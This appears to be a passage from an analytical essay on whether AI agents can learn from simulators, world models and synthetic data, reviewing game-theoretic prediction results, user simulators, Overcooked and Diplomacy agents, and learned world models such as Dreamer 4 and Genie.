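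An agent can avoid the endless loop by stopping after a few levels ("it expects me to wait, so it will go first"), but this assumes that the other agent reasons through fewer levels than it does. Or it can look for a fixed point, a set of predictions that remain true when everyone acts on them. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player expects heads, she shows tails. But if the first player expects her to do that, he shows tails too, and her prediction is wrong. The only fixed point is for both players to choose at random with equal odds and to expect the same of each other. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

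### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that two players who repeat a game forever can learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. Each player knows his own rewards and starts with a probability for every strategy he thinks the other might use, where a strategy is a complete rule for responding to whatever has happened so far. He updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and always plays the best response to them. If each player gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth, both will eventually predict the game accurately and reach this approximate equilibrium.

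The grain of truth, meaning the probability w that a player gives the true strategy, can be tiny. His forecast for any sequence of moves is at least w times the true probability, so the expected total of his excess surprise over the whole game is at most log₂(1/w) bits. If w is one in a million, this limit is about 20 bits however long the game lasts, so his errors must shrink toward zero.

Giving both players a grain of truth is surprisingly hard. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Suppose each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until betrayed, and then always betray. The best response is another strategy of the same kind, so the beliefs contain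 a grain of truth. But if the players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider. Adding that response doesn't solve the problem, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, because this changes the opponent's beliefs, and with them the opponent's best response.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found that this difficulty is general, because every method of prediction has an opponent that defeats it. This opponent plays left whenever the method gives "left" a probability of one half or less, and otherwise plays right, so the forecast is always wrong by at least one half. A player therefore has to leave some strategies out of consideration. Nachbar proved that in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other games, if both players can learn to predict a neutral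 set of strategies, that set lacks a best response for at least one of them. "Neutral" means, among other things, that the set treats both players alike, includes strategies without randomness, and still contains any of its strategies after their moves are relabelled. For example, if players can learn to predict every opponent that remembers up to ten rounds, their own best strategies need to remember more than ten. Nachbar claimed only that a failure to predict cannot be ruled out, not that it is likely.

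Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a stronger conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs or how they learn. In their version of matching pennies, the prizes are snacks and drinks, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. If one player is sure to show heads, a good predictor will exploit it, so both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random. A perfectly rational player does that only when both choices are worth exactly the same to her. If she expects her opponent to show heads with probability 0.127, for example, her tastes must satisfy an exact equation containing that number. When her tastes could lie anywhere within a range, the probability that they satisfy the equation is zero. As a result, according to the paper's abstract, some forecasts are substantially wrong a positive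 fraction of the time.

The theorem applies to players who act on the slightest difference in value and learn about each other only from past moves. Customers are less exact, and they usually want the robot to understand them. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer real data to simulated data, because its players learn only from real games against the real opponent. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may find regularities that the players can't use. For example, the long-run share of heads can stabilise even while the players keep mispredicting each other's next move.

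### Solutions that no computer can run

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that does contain a grain of truth. It includes every strategy a computer can carry out and the relevant best responses. Their agents consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a program will output 1 with a probability above some number, even if the program itself consults the oracle. When the probability is exactly that number, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program uses the oracle to predict which output it is more likely to give and then gives the other. The oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, so the program outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and there is no contradiction.

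No computer can calculate the oracle's answers. The best available substitute is a program whose preliminary answers eventually become correct, but it never indicates when they have. Leike and colleagues also showed that a grain of truth isn't always enough when the agents don't know what game they are playing. In one example, an agent wins only a third of the time and always shows the same side of the coin, because it began with a strong belief that showing the other side would end all future reward. Agents avoid this trap and approach a Nash equilibrium if they explore by repeatedly picking a plausible hypothesis at random and acting as if it were true.

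Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 work, which Leike and Taylor also co-wrote, hadn't fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof. Nachbar's result doesn't apply to their set of strategies because some random strategies in it have no deterministic counterpart there. Foster and Young's doesn't apply because rewards can't vary by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can make two choices exactly equal in value. But all the players must share one oracle, which selects the same fixed point for everyone. Strangers who meet at a narrow gap share nothing comparable, except perhaps local custom.

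Meulemans and colleagues extended this work to agents that also predict their own actions. If such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, it can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate. Their ideal predictor is a fixed point of the agents' beliefs about one another, so it gives an answer without simulating an endless chain of minds. They compare it to a language model trained on records of agents predicting one another, which also avoids an endless loop. But they say that training a network to reliably approximate the ideal predictor is an open problem.

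So equal complexity, Sutton's reason for calling other people's minds intractable to model, doesn't by itself stop two agents from learning to predict each other. But the Big World Hypothesis is about agents with limited memory and time, and the agents in these proofs have unlimited amounts of both.

Practical methods have more modest goals. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) ranks them by sophistication, from least to most: ignoring the other agents' changes, forgetting old observations, preparing for particular kinds of opponent, learning models of opponents, and reasoning about what opponents believe. Forgetting is close to what Sutton recommends, since an agent that keeps adjusting to recent behaviour can cope with people it doesn't understand.

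### Averages are easier than individuals

A delivery company that wants to know how many customers prefer evening deliveries needs only an average. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-4 could predict such averages, using 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. They asked the model how people would respond to each version of a survey. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was just as high for experiments that hadn't been published when the model was trained, so it can't simply have memorised the results.

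Predicting one person is harder. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered questions in the role of each person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model gave the same answer as the real person about 69 per cent of the time. The participants themselves repeated only 81 per cent of their answers two weeks later, so the simulations matched the original answers 85 per cent as well as the participants did. Simulations based only on demographic details reached about 71 per cent on this relative measure. The interviews improved accuracy, but much of it came from demographic details alone.

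Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported much weaker results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. Each digital twin was a language model given one person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged about 0.2, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, and the detailed personal data did little to improve predictions of the population's average.

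These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Park and colleagues measured agreement, whereas Peng and colleagues' correlation measured how well the twins captured differences between people. If 70 per cent of people give the same answer to a question, a simulator that gives that answer for everyone is right 70 per cent of the time but can't tell any two people apart. The twins also answered questions from new experiments, many of them unlike anything in their data.

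Another approach is to train a model on human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open language model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, was better than specialised psychological models at predicting the choices of people who weren't in its training data.

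Critics doubt that Centaur works as people do. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) replaced an experiment's instructions with an order to give one fixed answer. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It can therefore predict familiar experiments accurately and still be wrong about how people would react to a change, which is what an agent in training needs to know.

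### Partners who learned different habits

When an agent acts, other people respond to what it does, so even an accurate survey of their opinions may not prepare it for those responses. The clearest evidence comes from games such as Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points by serving soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) tested agents that had trained with copies of themselves. They worked very well together, but when paired with a simple model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with it. The same pattern appeared with real people, though it was weaker. A planning program also benefited from having a model of its human partner, but only when the model was exactly right.

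Copies fail here for a different reason than in Go. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy does at least as well on average against a stranger as against a copy. Cooperation offers no such guarantee, because it can have several good solutions that are incompatible with each other. Cars that practise only with copies of themselves might all learn to drive on the left, which would be perfectly safe among themselves but dangerous in a town where everyone drives on the right.

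Later researchers trained Overcooked agents with more varied simulated partners, but varied partners may still not reflect what people want. In one kitchen, onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup, so partners trained only to score points all make onion soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that an agent trained with such partners can spoil the plan of a person who wants to cook tomatoes. The training data lacked partners with harmless preferences that lower the score.

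Training with more varied simulated partners has helped agents cooperate with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes agents that trained with partners who had deliberately different habits. In one Overcooked kitchen, they scored higher with real people than the 3.25 points that people averaged with an expert human partner, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with agents that had trained with a range of imperfect simulated partners. The agents cooperated well, but mixed teams generally scored lower than teams of agents, which the researchers attribute to differences in the participants' experience. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), a study with 73 people, reports that varying both the partners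 and the kitchens led to better cooperation than earlier methods. Simulated partners are now good enough to train agents that cooperate usefully with strangers, at least in the tiny world of Overcooked.

In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, variety came from real people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent without human data for the version of the game without conversation. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full game it learned a style that didn't fit with agents trained on human games. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues therefore anchored self-play to human play. Roughly, each agent tried to maximise

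expected score − λ × KL(its policy ‖ a policy that imitates people)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the agent's choices are from human ones. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary self-play, and a very large λ makes the agent simply imitate people. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two agents trained with values of λ between these extremes had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Cicero, an agent from Meta that also negotiated in writing, used a similar penalty for departing from human choices. In 40 online games against 82 people in 2022, it scored more than twice the human average.

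Records from human players were enough to make simulated Diplomacy players useful, without anyone writing down what those people were thinking. But the agents needed this human data to learn which habits to expect, so their success supports Sutton against anyone who hopes to do without such data altogether.

### Simulated users of AI assistants

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that an intelligent assistant has to know what its user wants. Many developers now train or test assistants with a language model that simulates the user, because real users are slower and cost more.

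*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 real people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests such as returning an order or changing a flight. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and showed little realistic frustration or vagueness. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with real people. More capable language models didn't necessarily simulate customers more realistically.

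The size and direction of the error can vary, which makes it hard to correct. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that agents' success rates on τ-bench's shopping tasks changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated customers made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones.

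One likely cause is that developers train these models to be good assistants, which means being clear, patient and thorough. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a small model on the users' side of real conversations. GPT-4o, as the assistant, solved 74.6 per cent of mathematics and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4 per cent when the new model did. A score can therefore depend heavily on the simulator, but we cannot tell from this comparison which figure is closer to what real users would get.

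The gap can be far larger when users don't know what information matters. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used other sources such as a search engine. Tests with simulated patients didn't predict this failure.

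Simulated users can still be good enough for some purposes. *SimulatorArena* (2025) draws on 909 conversations in which real people used assistants for mathematics tutoring or writing. Assistant ratings from simulators given profiles of those people had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the human ratings. A developer could use such a simulator to discard weak assistants, but not to choose between two that are nearly equal.

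There is also evidence that training with simulated users can benefit real ones. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewarded an assistant for replies that led to better results later in a simulated conversation, which taught it to ask about the user's aims. In a test with 201 people, the assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent. The simulated users were surely wrong in many details, but they were accurate enough to teach the assistant that asking questions early can prevent trouble later.

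How good a user simulator has to be depends partly on what the assistant can do. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple environment that requires a model with infinitely many internal states if an agent may do anything in it. When the environment is connected to a controller that uses only a few patterns of action, a finite model can predict everything that happens between them. Similarly, a delivery company whose app offers customers three buttons only needs to predict which one they will press. If it replaces the buttons with an assistant that can propose anything, it needs to predict how people will respond to proposals nobody has made to them before.

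A finite model of other people is reliable only while the controller interacting with them stays the same, and training changes the controller. For example, a simulator built from customers' conversations with last year's assistant is based on how they responded to that assistant. If the new assistant learns to bargain, flatter or apologise more often, the simulator's predictions of how people will react become guesses, which the developers can check only with real customers.

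## Do simulators learned from data avoid the problem?

A simulator built from customers' old conversations is a world model. Sutton's complaint to Sequoia Capital was about the little programs that people write. Nobody writes the rules of a world model, so it may capture mechanisms that no engineer thought of, but it can learn them only from its recordings.

### How a computer learns a simulator

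Training a world model requires recordings of observations and of the actions taken between them. At each step the model receives the history h and the next action a, and has to predict the next observation o. In the simplest version, training adjusts the model ρ̂ to minimise the average of

−log ρ̂(o | h, a)

This number is large when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened. With unlimited recordings, the average equals a constant, which represents the world's own unpredictability, plus

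Σ d(h, a) × KL( ρ(· | h, a) ‖ ρ̂(· | h, a) )

Here d(h, a) is the share of recorded steps in which action a follows history h, and KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a never follows h in the recordings, d(h, a) is zero and that term vanishes, so the model can predict anything for that case without affecting its training score.

Suppose the delivery robot's makers record 10,000 descents from kerbs, all slow. A model trained on these recordings can learn how the robot tilts and how its wheels slip on wet stone without anyone writing an equation. But training doesn't test its predictions for fast descents, so it has to extrapolate from similar cases. With a physics engine, engineers have to enter the robot's mass, suspension and friction, but the engine can calculate a descent that nobody has recorded, because the laws of motion hold at any speed.

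To train a policy inside a world model, designers start from a recorded situation and let the policy choose an action. The model generates the next observation, the policy chooses another action, and the cycle repeats, while another learned component predicts the rewards. Training then changes the policy to increase the predicted rewards, without any actions in the real environment.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

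*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses this method for Dreamer 4, an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools in a vast, randomly generated landscape. The data were 2,541 hours of play by paid players, including their mouse and keyboard actions and a log of events such as obtaining an item. One network compresses each video frame. Another learns to restore the compressed next frame from a noisy version, given the earlier frames and actions. It can then generate a new frame by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in four passes.

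Dreamer 4 next learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards, then practised inside the model. Training made imagined actions more likely if they turned out at least as well as expected, and less likely otherwise. A penalty kept the policy close to the imitation of human play, which probably also kept it in situations the model had learned about.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the actual game, in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. Experienced people need about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. No earlier agent trained only on fixed recordings had found one. An agent that started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and only imitated the players made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of episodes. Dreamer 4 also did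 better after practising inside its world model than when it only imitated the players, especially on the harder items.

So a policy can learn useful behaviour in a world model and use it in the original environment. But people gave Dreamer 4 much of the plan by defining 20 smaller tasks and prompting the agent with them in a fixed order that led to diamonds.

To test Dreamer 4's world model, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and succeeded at 14. The comparable figure for the best earlier model, Oasis, was five. Oasis generated large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change for no reason. Hafner and colleagues call the model "far from a full clone of the game". Minecraft is a program that people wrote, so a perfect simulator of it already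 exists, but 2,541 hours of recordings weren't enough to reproduce it.

Another experiment separated what the model learned from videos and what it learned from actions. The researchers gave it all the videos but only 100 hours of the matching mouse and keyboard actions, and by one measure of image accuracy it got 85 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions. They also trained a model on actions from only the game's ordinary landscape, plus videos without actions from two very different regions, one of them full of lava. It still predicted the effects of actions in those regions fairly well, with 76 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions. But a model that had never seen videos of the lava region made poor predictions there, because knowing what actions do didn't tell it what the region contained.

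### Does more video fill the gaps?

Developers of large video models hope to fill such gaps by training on far more varied video than any robot or car could record. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a world from a written description and let a user move around in it. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a version that produced 24 frames a second and stayed consistent for a few minutes. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced its successor, with sound and more natural human movement, on 27 October 2026. Three weeks later, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for some paying subscribers.

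Google DeepMind describes the ability to explore an "unlimited range" of realistic environments as an important step towards general AI, but a model can generate any number of environments without their contents behaving correctly. The company's *Genie 4* page lists several limitations: objects can drift or change, interactions between several independent agents are hard to model, and sessions last only a few minutes. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* gives two minutes as the limit for a consistent scene. Google DeepMind's page also shows an experiment in which another AI model plans a robot's task and Genie 4 generates the result. The page gives no results from a real robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether the plan would have worked on one.

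In *The Waymo World Model*, the self-driving car company Waymo (2026) describes adapting Genie 3 to generate what its cars' cameras and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) would record. Waymo argues that a model trained only on a company's own driving learns from limited experience, while Genie 3 has also learned from a huge, diverse collection of videos. Waymo's model can therefore generate events its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers can also replay a real drive and ask what would have happened if the car had not given way.

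Learning from videos is a good answer to the complaint that simulators lack rare situations. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that they get consequences wrong. Plenty of videos show how elephants walk, but few show how an elephant reacts to a car that brakes late. The lidar readings have a similar weakness. The videos contain none, so the model has to infer them from what it learned in later training on Waymo's own sensors. Waymo could check both by leaving some rare events that its cars recorded out of the training data and comparing the model's version with the recordings. The announcement shows many generated scenes but reports no such measurements.

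### Testing robots in generated video

Researchers have compared learned simulators with reality most carefully when using them to test robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings and used it to predict how well eight versions of a robot policy would perform. They compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials on five tasks. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

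The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects and backgrounds to the scenes, then recreated these scenes with real objects. For one policy, the simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects to pick up would reduce performance the most, a new background less, and nearby toys the least. The team also found potentially unsafe behaviour in the simulator and reproduced it on a real robot. These tests would have been difficult with a hand-written simulator, in which someone has to model every object. However, each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds.

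Later papers report even closer agreement. *ProWorld* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and real success rates for three policies on four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gives 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 real trials. But in the second test, the model received the first image from each trial and the actions the robot had taken. The policy had chosen those actions from images of the real scene, so the model's images never had to be good enough to guide the policy.

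A simulator can also predict how often a policy fails without predicting why. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models could reproduce the failures of robot policies. It sorted failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the basket instead of the cloth, and execution errors, such as dropping the cloth. On one set of two-armed tasks, the models' rates for these errors were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Even the model that best tracked the policies' success rates was poor at predicting the stage at which each policy failed.

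Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that make a policy much less successful. For example, moving a basket slightly might cut the true success rate from 80 to 20 per cent, while the world model shows a fall only to 60. The models understated the change in 95 per cent of the comparisons on the two-armed tasks. A developer who relied on the models would think the policy was safe in conditions where it fails. On these tasks, the models were compared with a hand-written simulator, which has errors of its own, but they were meant to imitate that simulator.

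Many robot recordings are demonstrations of success, which may explain why some learned simulators predict success too often. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that standard models tended to show a robot succeeding after it had missed its grasp. Further training to make the model follow the robot's actions more faithfully cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a hand-written simulator. ProWorld's designers added simulated failures to the training data for the same reason. Hafner and colleagues had taken a similar precaution with Dreamer 4. They trained the policy to imitate only the relevant successes, but trained the world model on an even sample of all the recordings so that its predictions wouldn't be biased toward success.

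### Rules or surface patterns?

A model that had learned the laws of motion could predict a fast descent from slow ones. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues tested whether video models learn such laws by training them on clips of simple shapes that rolled, collided or flew through the air in an exact simulator. The models were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range. Outside it, their errors were roughly ten times larger, and bigger models and more clips didn't solve the problem. A model that had seen only red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square, apparently because it matched the new clip to the training example with the same colour.

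The models did much better with new combinations of familiar things. When Kang and colleagues increased the number of scene types in the training data from 6 to 60, the share of physically implausible videos fell from 67 to 10 per cent. This partly supports the developers who rely on scale, because real video already covers a wide range of speeds, sizes and materials, and many new scenes will be new combinations within that range. But it gives little reason to expect a model to be right about conditions more extreme than any in its training data.

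Vafa, Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in sequence models, which predict the next item in a list. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and could find routes between new pairs of places. But they often treated two routes to the same junction as leading to different places. A street map reconstructed from one network's directions contained impossible streets that crossed over others.

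These errors hardly mattered on ordinary journeys. But when the researchers forced one of the networks to take small random detours, at about one turn in a hundred, it completed only around two thirds of its journeys. A network trained on random wandering coped much better than the one trained on efficient routes, because efficient routes leave out the places where a lost driver ends up.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The force law that best fit its answers was nothing like Newton's and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

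A later paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), suggests that this failure was not inevitable. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained a similar network to predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to the positions it learned from. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces. But the researchers had to supply the assumption that the recent past is enough to determine what comes next. That is true of planets but not of customers, who may remember a late parcel for months, so an engineer still has to know the environment to decide whether to make that assumption.

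These tests mostly judge a network by its answers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose looking inside it instead. They use the term for an internal representation of the world's state, and don't require the network to simulate anything. Suppose w is the state of the world, α(w) is what the network observes, and f₁ turns this into the network's internal activations. The network has a model of the world if some simple function g recovers a simplified state φ(w) from those activations:

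g( f₁( α(w) ) ) = φ(w)

For a robot vacuum cleaner, φ(w) might be the robot's position on a floor plan. Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out trivial cases. The model is learned only if no equally simple function can read the position directly from the camera image, and emergent only if none can read it from the network's output. It is causal if changing it inside the network changes the robot's movements accordingly. It may also be local, meaning it works only for some inputs. Li and colleagues expect that general-purpose systems will have local models at best.

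By these criteria, perfect predictions don't prove that a network has a model, since a table of every position in noughts and crosses would predict the game perfectly without one. Having a model also doesn't guarantee that the network always uses it. Li and others had earlier trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations, and altering that representation changed the moves it predicted. But later researchers found that the same network also relied on unreliable shortcuts. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could satisfy all their criteria and still be a poor simulator for training a policy.

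### What should a model predict?

Sutton makes a different objection, that world models of this kind predict the wrong things. In a talk in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, he said it was extremely narrow to treat a world model as a low-level physics simulator, according to the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026). He thinks a model should contain high-level knowledge and answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

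His proposed design, OaK, would do this with options, which are courses of action that last for many steps. In the standard mathematics of options, a model of option k predicts the total reward R(s, k) collected on the way and the probability P(s′ | s, k) of ending in each state s′, with later outcomes discounted. An agent in state s can then value the option as

R(s, k) + Σ P(s′ | s, k) V(s′)

For the delivery robot, an option might be "return to the depot", which takes ten minutes. A video model running at 20 frames a second would need 12,000 predictions in a row to simulate the trip, and small errors could build up. An option model makes one prediction, which the robot can compare directly with how its trips turn out.

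However, each trip provides 12,000 examples for the video model and only one for the option model. An option model also depends on how the robot carries out the option, so its predictions go out of date when the robot learns a better route. Sutton's example of a job shows how scarce the data can be. A person may change jobs only a few times in a lifetime, so most of what anyone knows about how a job affects happiness comes from other people. An agent that learned only from its own experience would find this effect harder to predict than the physics that Sutton wants to leave out.

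This view is also in some tension with his case against synthetic data, where his examples included friction and motor wear, which are both low-level physics. The two views are compatible if an agent learns its motor skills directly from experience and uses a model only for larger plans. A simulator's errors about friction would then be a reason not to train motor skills in it, but not a reason to distrust a plan for the whole day.

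Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that nobody in the field had yet learned a model and then planned with it, though he said there might be a counterexample. MuZero is one, since it learned its own model of Go and searched with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that a system discovers for itself, and criticised models that predict only the next second or millisecond. Dreamer 4 fits this criticism because its model predicts frames and people chose its 20 tasks.

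Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks that predicting every pixel is a mistake. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses the current list and the action to predict the next list. Training measures the error between the predicted and actual lists instead of between images, so the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. Training also needs some way to prevent the encoder from producing the same list for every observation, since it could then reduce the error to zero without learning anything useful.

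In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. It controlled real robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of the training data. At each step it searched for actions whose predicted result was close to a picture of the goal. Given pictures of the intermediate steps as well, it picked up and placed a cup in 80 per cent of trials and a box in 65 per cent. These experiments tested the model directly against reality, but the trials were few and the tasks simple.

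JEPA drops details that are hard to predict, but those details may still matter. The delivery robot can't predict whether a dog will turn left or right, but it must not ignore the dog. MuZero's rule is safer in this respect because it drops only what doesn't help predict rewards, values and good moves. But MuZero needs rewards to learn from, and ordinary video doesn't contain them. JEPA can learn from ordinary video, but its encoder may leave out something a later task requires.

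### What new experience can correct

Learned simulators get from data much of what engineers would otherwise have to know. Nobody had to write down how cloth folds or how a Minecraft furnace works, but people still chose the recordings, the rewards, the length of the model's memory and the tasks. Sutton's argument about size also still applies, because even a model with billions of parameters is tiny compared with the world. But the failures in these tests have more to do with what was missing from the data than with the size of the model, as the taxi network that learned from random wandering shows.

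Javed's solution is for the agent to collect the missing data itself. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of other players and never corrected its model in the game, but its predecessor, Dreamer 3, learned from its own play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every Dreamer agent trained on Minecraft discovered diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, without human examples. The comparison with Dreamer 4 isn't fair, because Dreamer 3 had simpler commands for making tools and could read its inventory directly. Still, Dreamer 3's result shows that an agent can improve its model and policy together from experience. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of corrective experience to Dreamer 4 too.

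An agent's own experience is especially useful for correcting a model's overoptimism. If the delivery robot's model wrongly predicts that the robot can cross a kerb at full speed, training will lead the policy to try it. The robot then falls over, and the recording contains the case the model got wrong, which a million more hours of careful driving might never have included.

Excessive pessimism is harder to correct. If the model wrongly predicts that a gate is always locked, the policy avoids the gate and the robot never finds out that it is open. The robot has to try some actions for which its model predicts poor results, just as the operator of the service station had to keep serving customers fast before any benefit appeared. In Minecraft, a failed experiment does no harm. On a street, a fall from a kerb may be acceptable if it improves the model, but a collision with a child is not,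 so the correction for the most dangerous errors has to come from a source other than the agent's own mistakes.

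## Can language models learn from text and tasks made by machines?

A language model can get a proof wrong a million times without hurting anyone, but a robot's mistakes on a street can injure people. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data a standard component of language-model training, and mentions an earlier project that rewrote two trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Sutton's "big mistake" remark was about this practice, so language models are the most direct test of his claim.

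### Facts and consequences

The mathematical result that best supports Sutton is the data-processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X everything that goes into a generator, and Y the data that come out. If Y depends on W only through X, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, the same measure that limited an agent's memory in the definition of k-complexity. Processing can lose information about the world but can't add any.

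Suppose the gate on the delivery robot's route is equally likely to be open or locked today, and a driver's note about it is right 90 per cent of the time. The note provides 0.53 bits of information about the gate, out of a possible 1. If a program turns the note into a full report but reverses its meaning 10 per cent of the time, the report provides only 0.32 bits. A better program could preserve all 0.53 bits, but ten thousand different reports based on that note couldn't provide more.

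The inequality is easy to misapply because X includes everything the generator has already learned. A large language model that has read about guide dogs can write stories that teach a small model about them, even though the information isn't new to the large model. Selection can also add information. If someone who knows the route picks the best of eight reports, the choice can convey up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of what that person knows.

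So synthetic data can't contain facts that were missing from everything used to produce and select them. The inequality doesn't show that the data are wrong, or that a task needs the missing facts.

Classical information theory takes no account of the work needed to reach a conclusion. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with AlphaZero, which learned from only the rules of a game and a short learning program. Its weights came to hold megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Classical theory counts almost none of this as new, because a learner with unlimited computing power could derive it all from the rules. But a learner with limited computing power needs that knowledge to play like a champion rather than a beginner.

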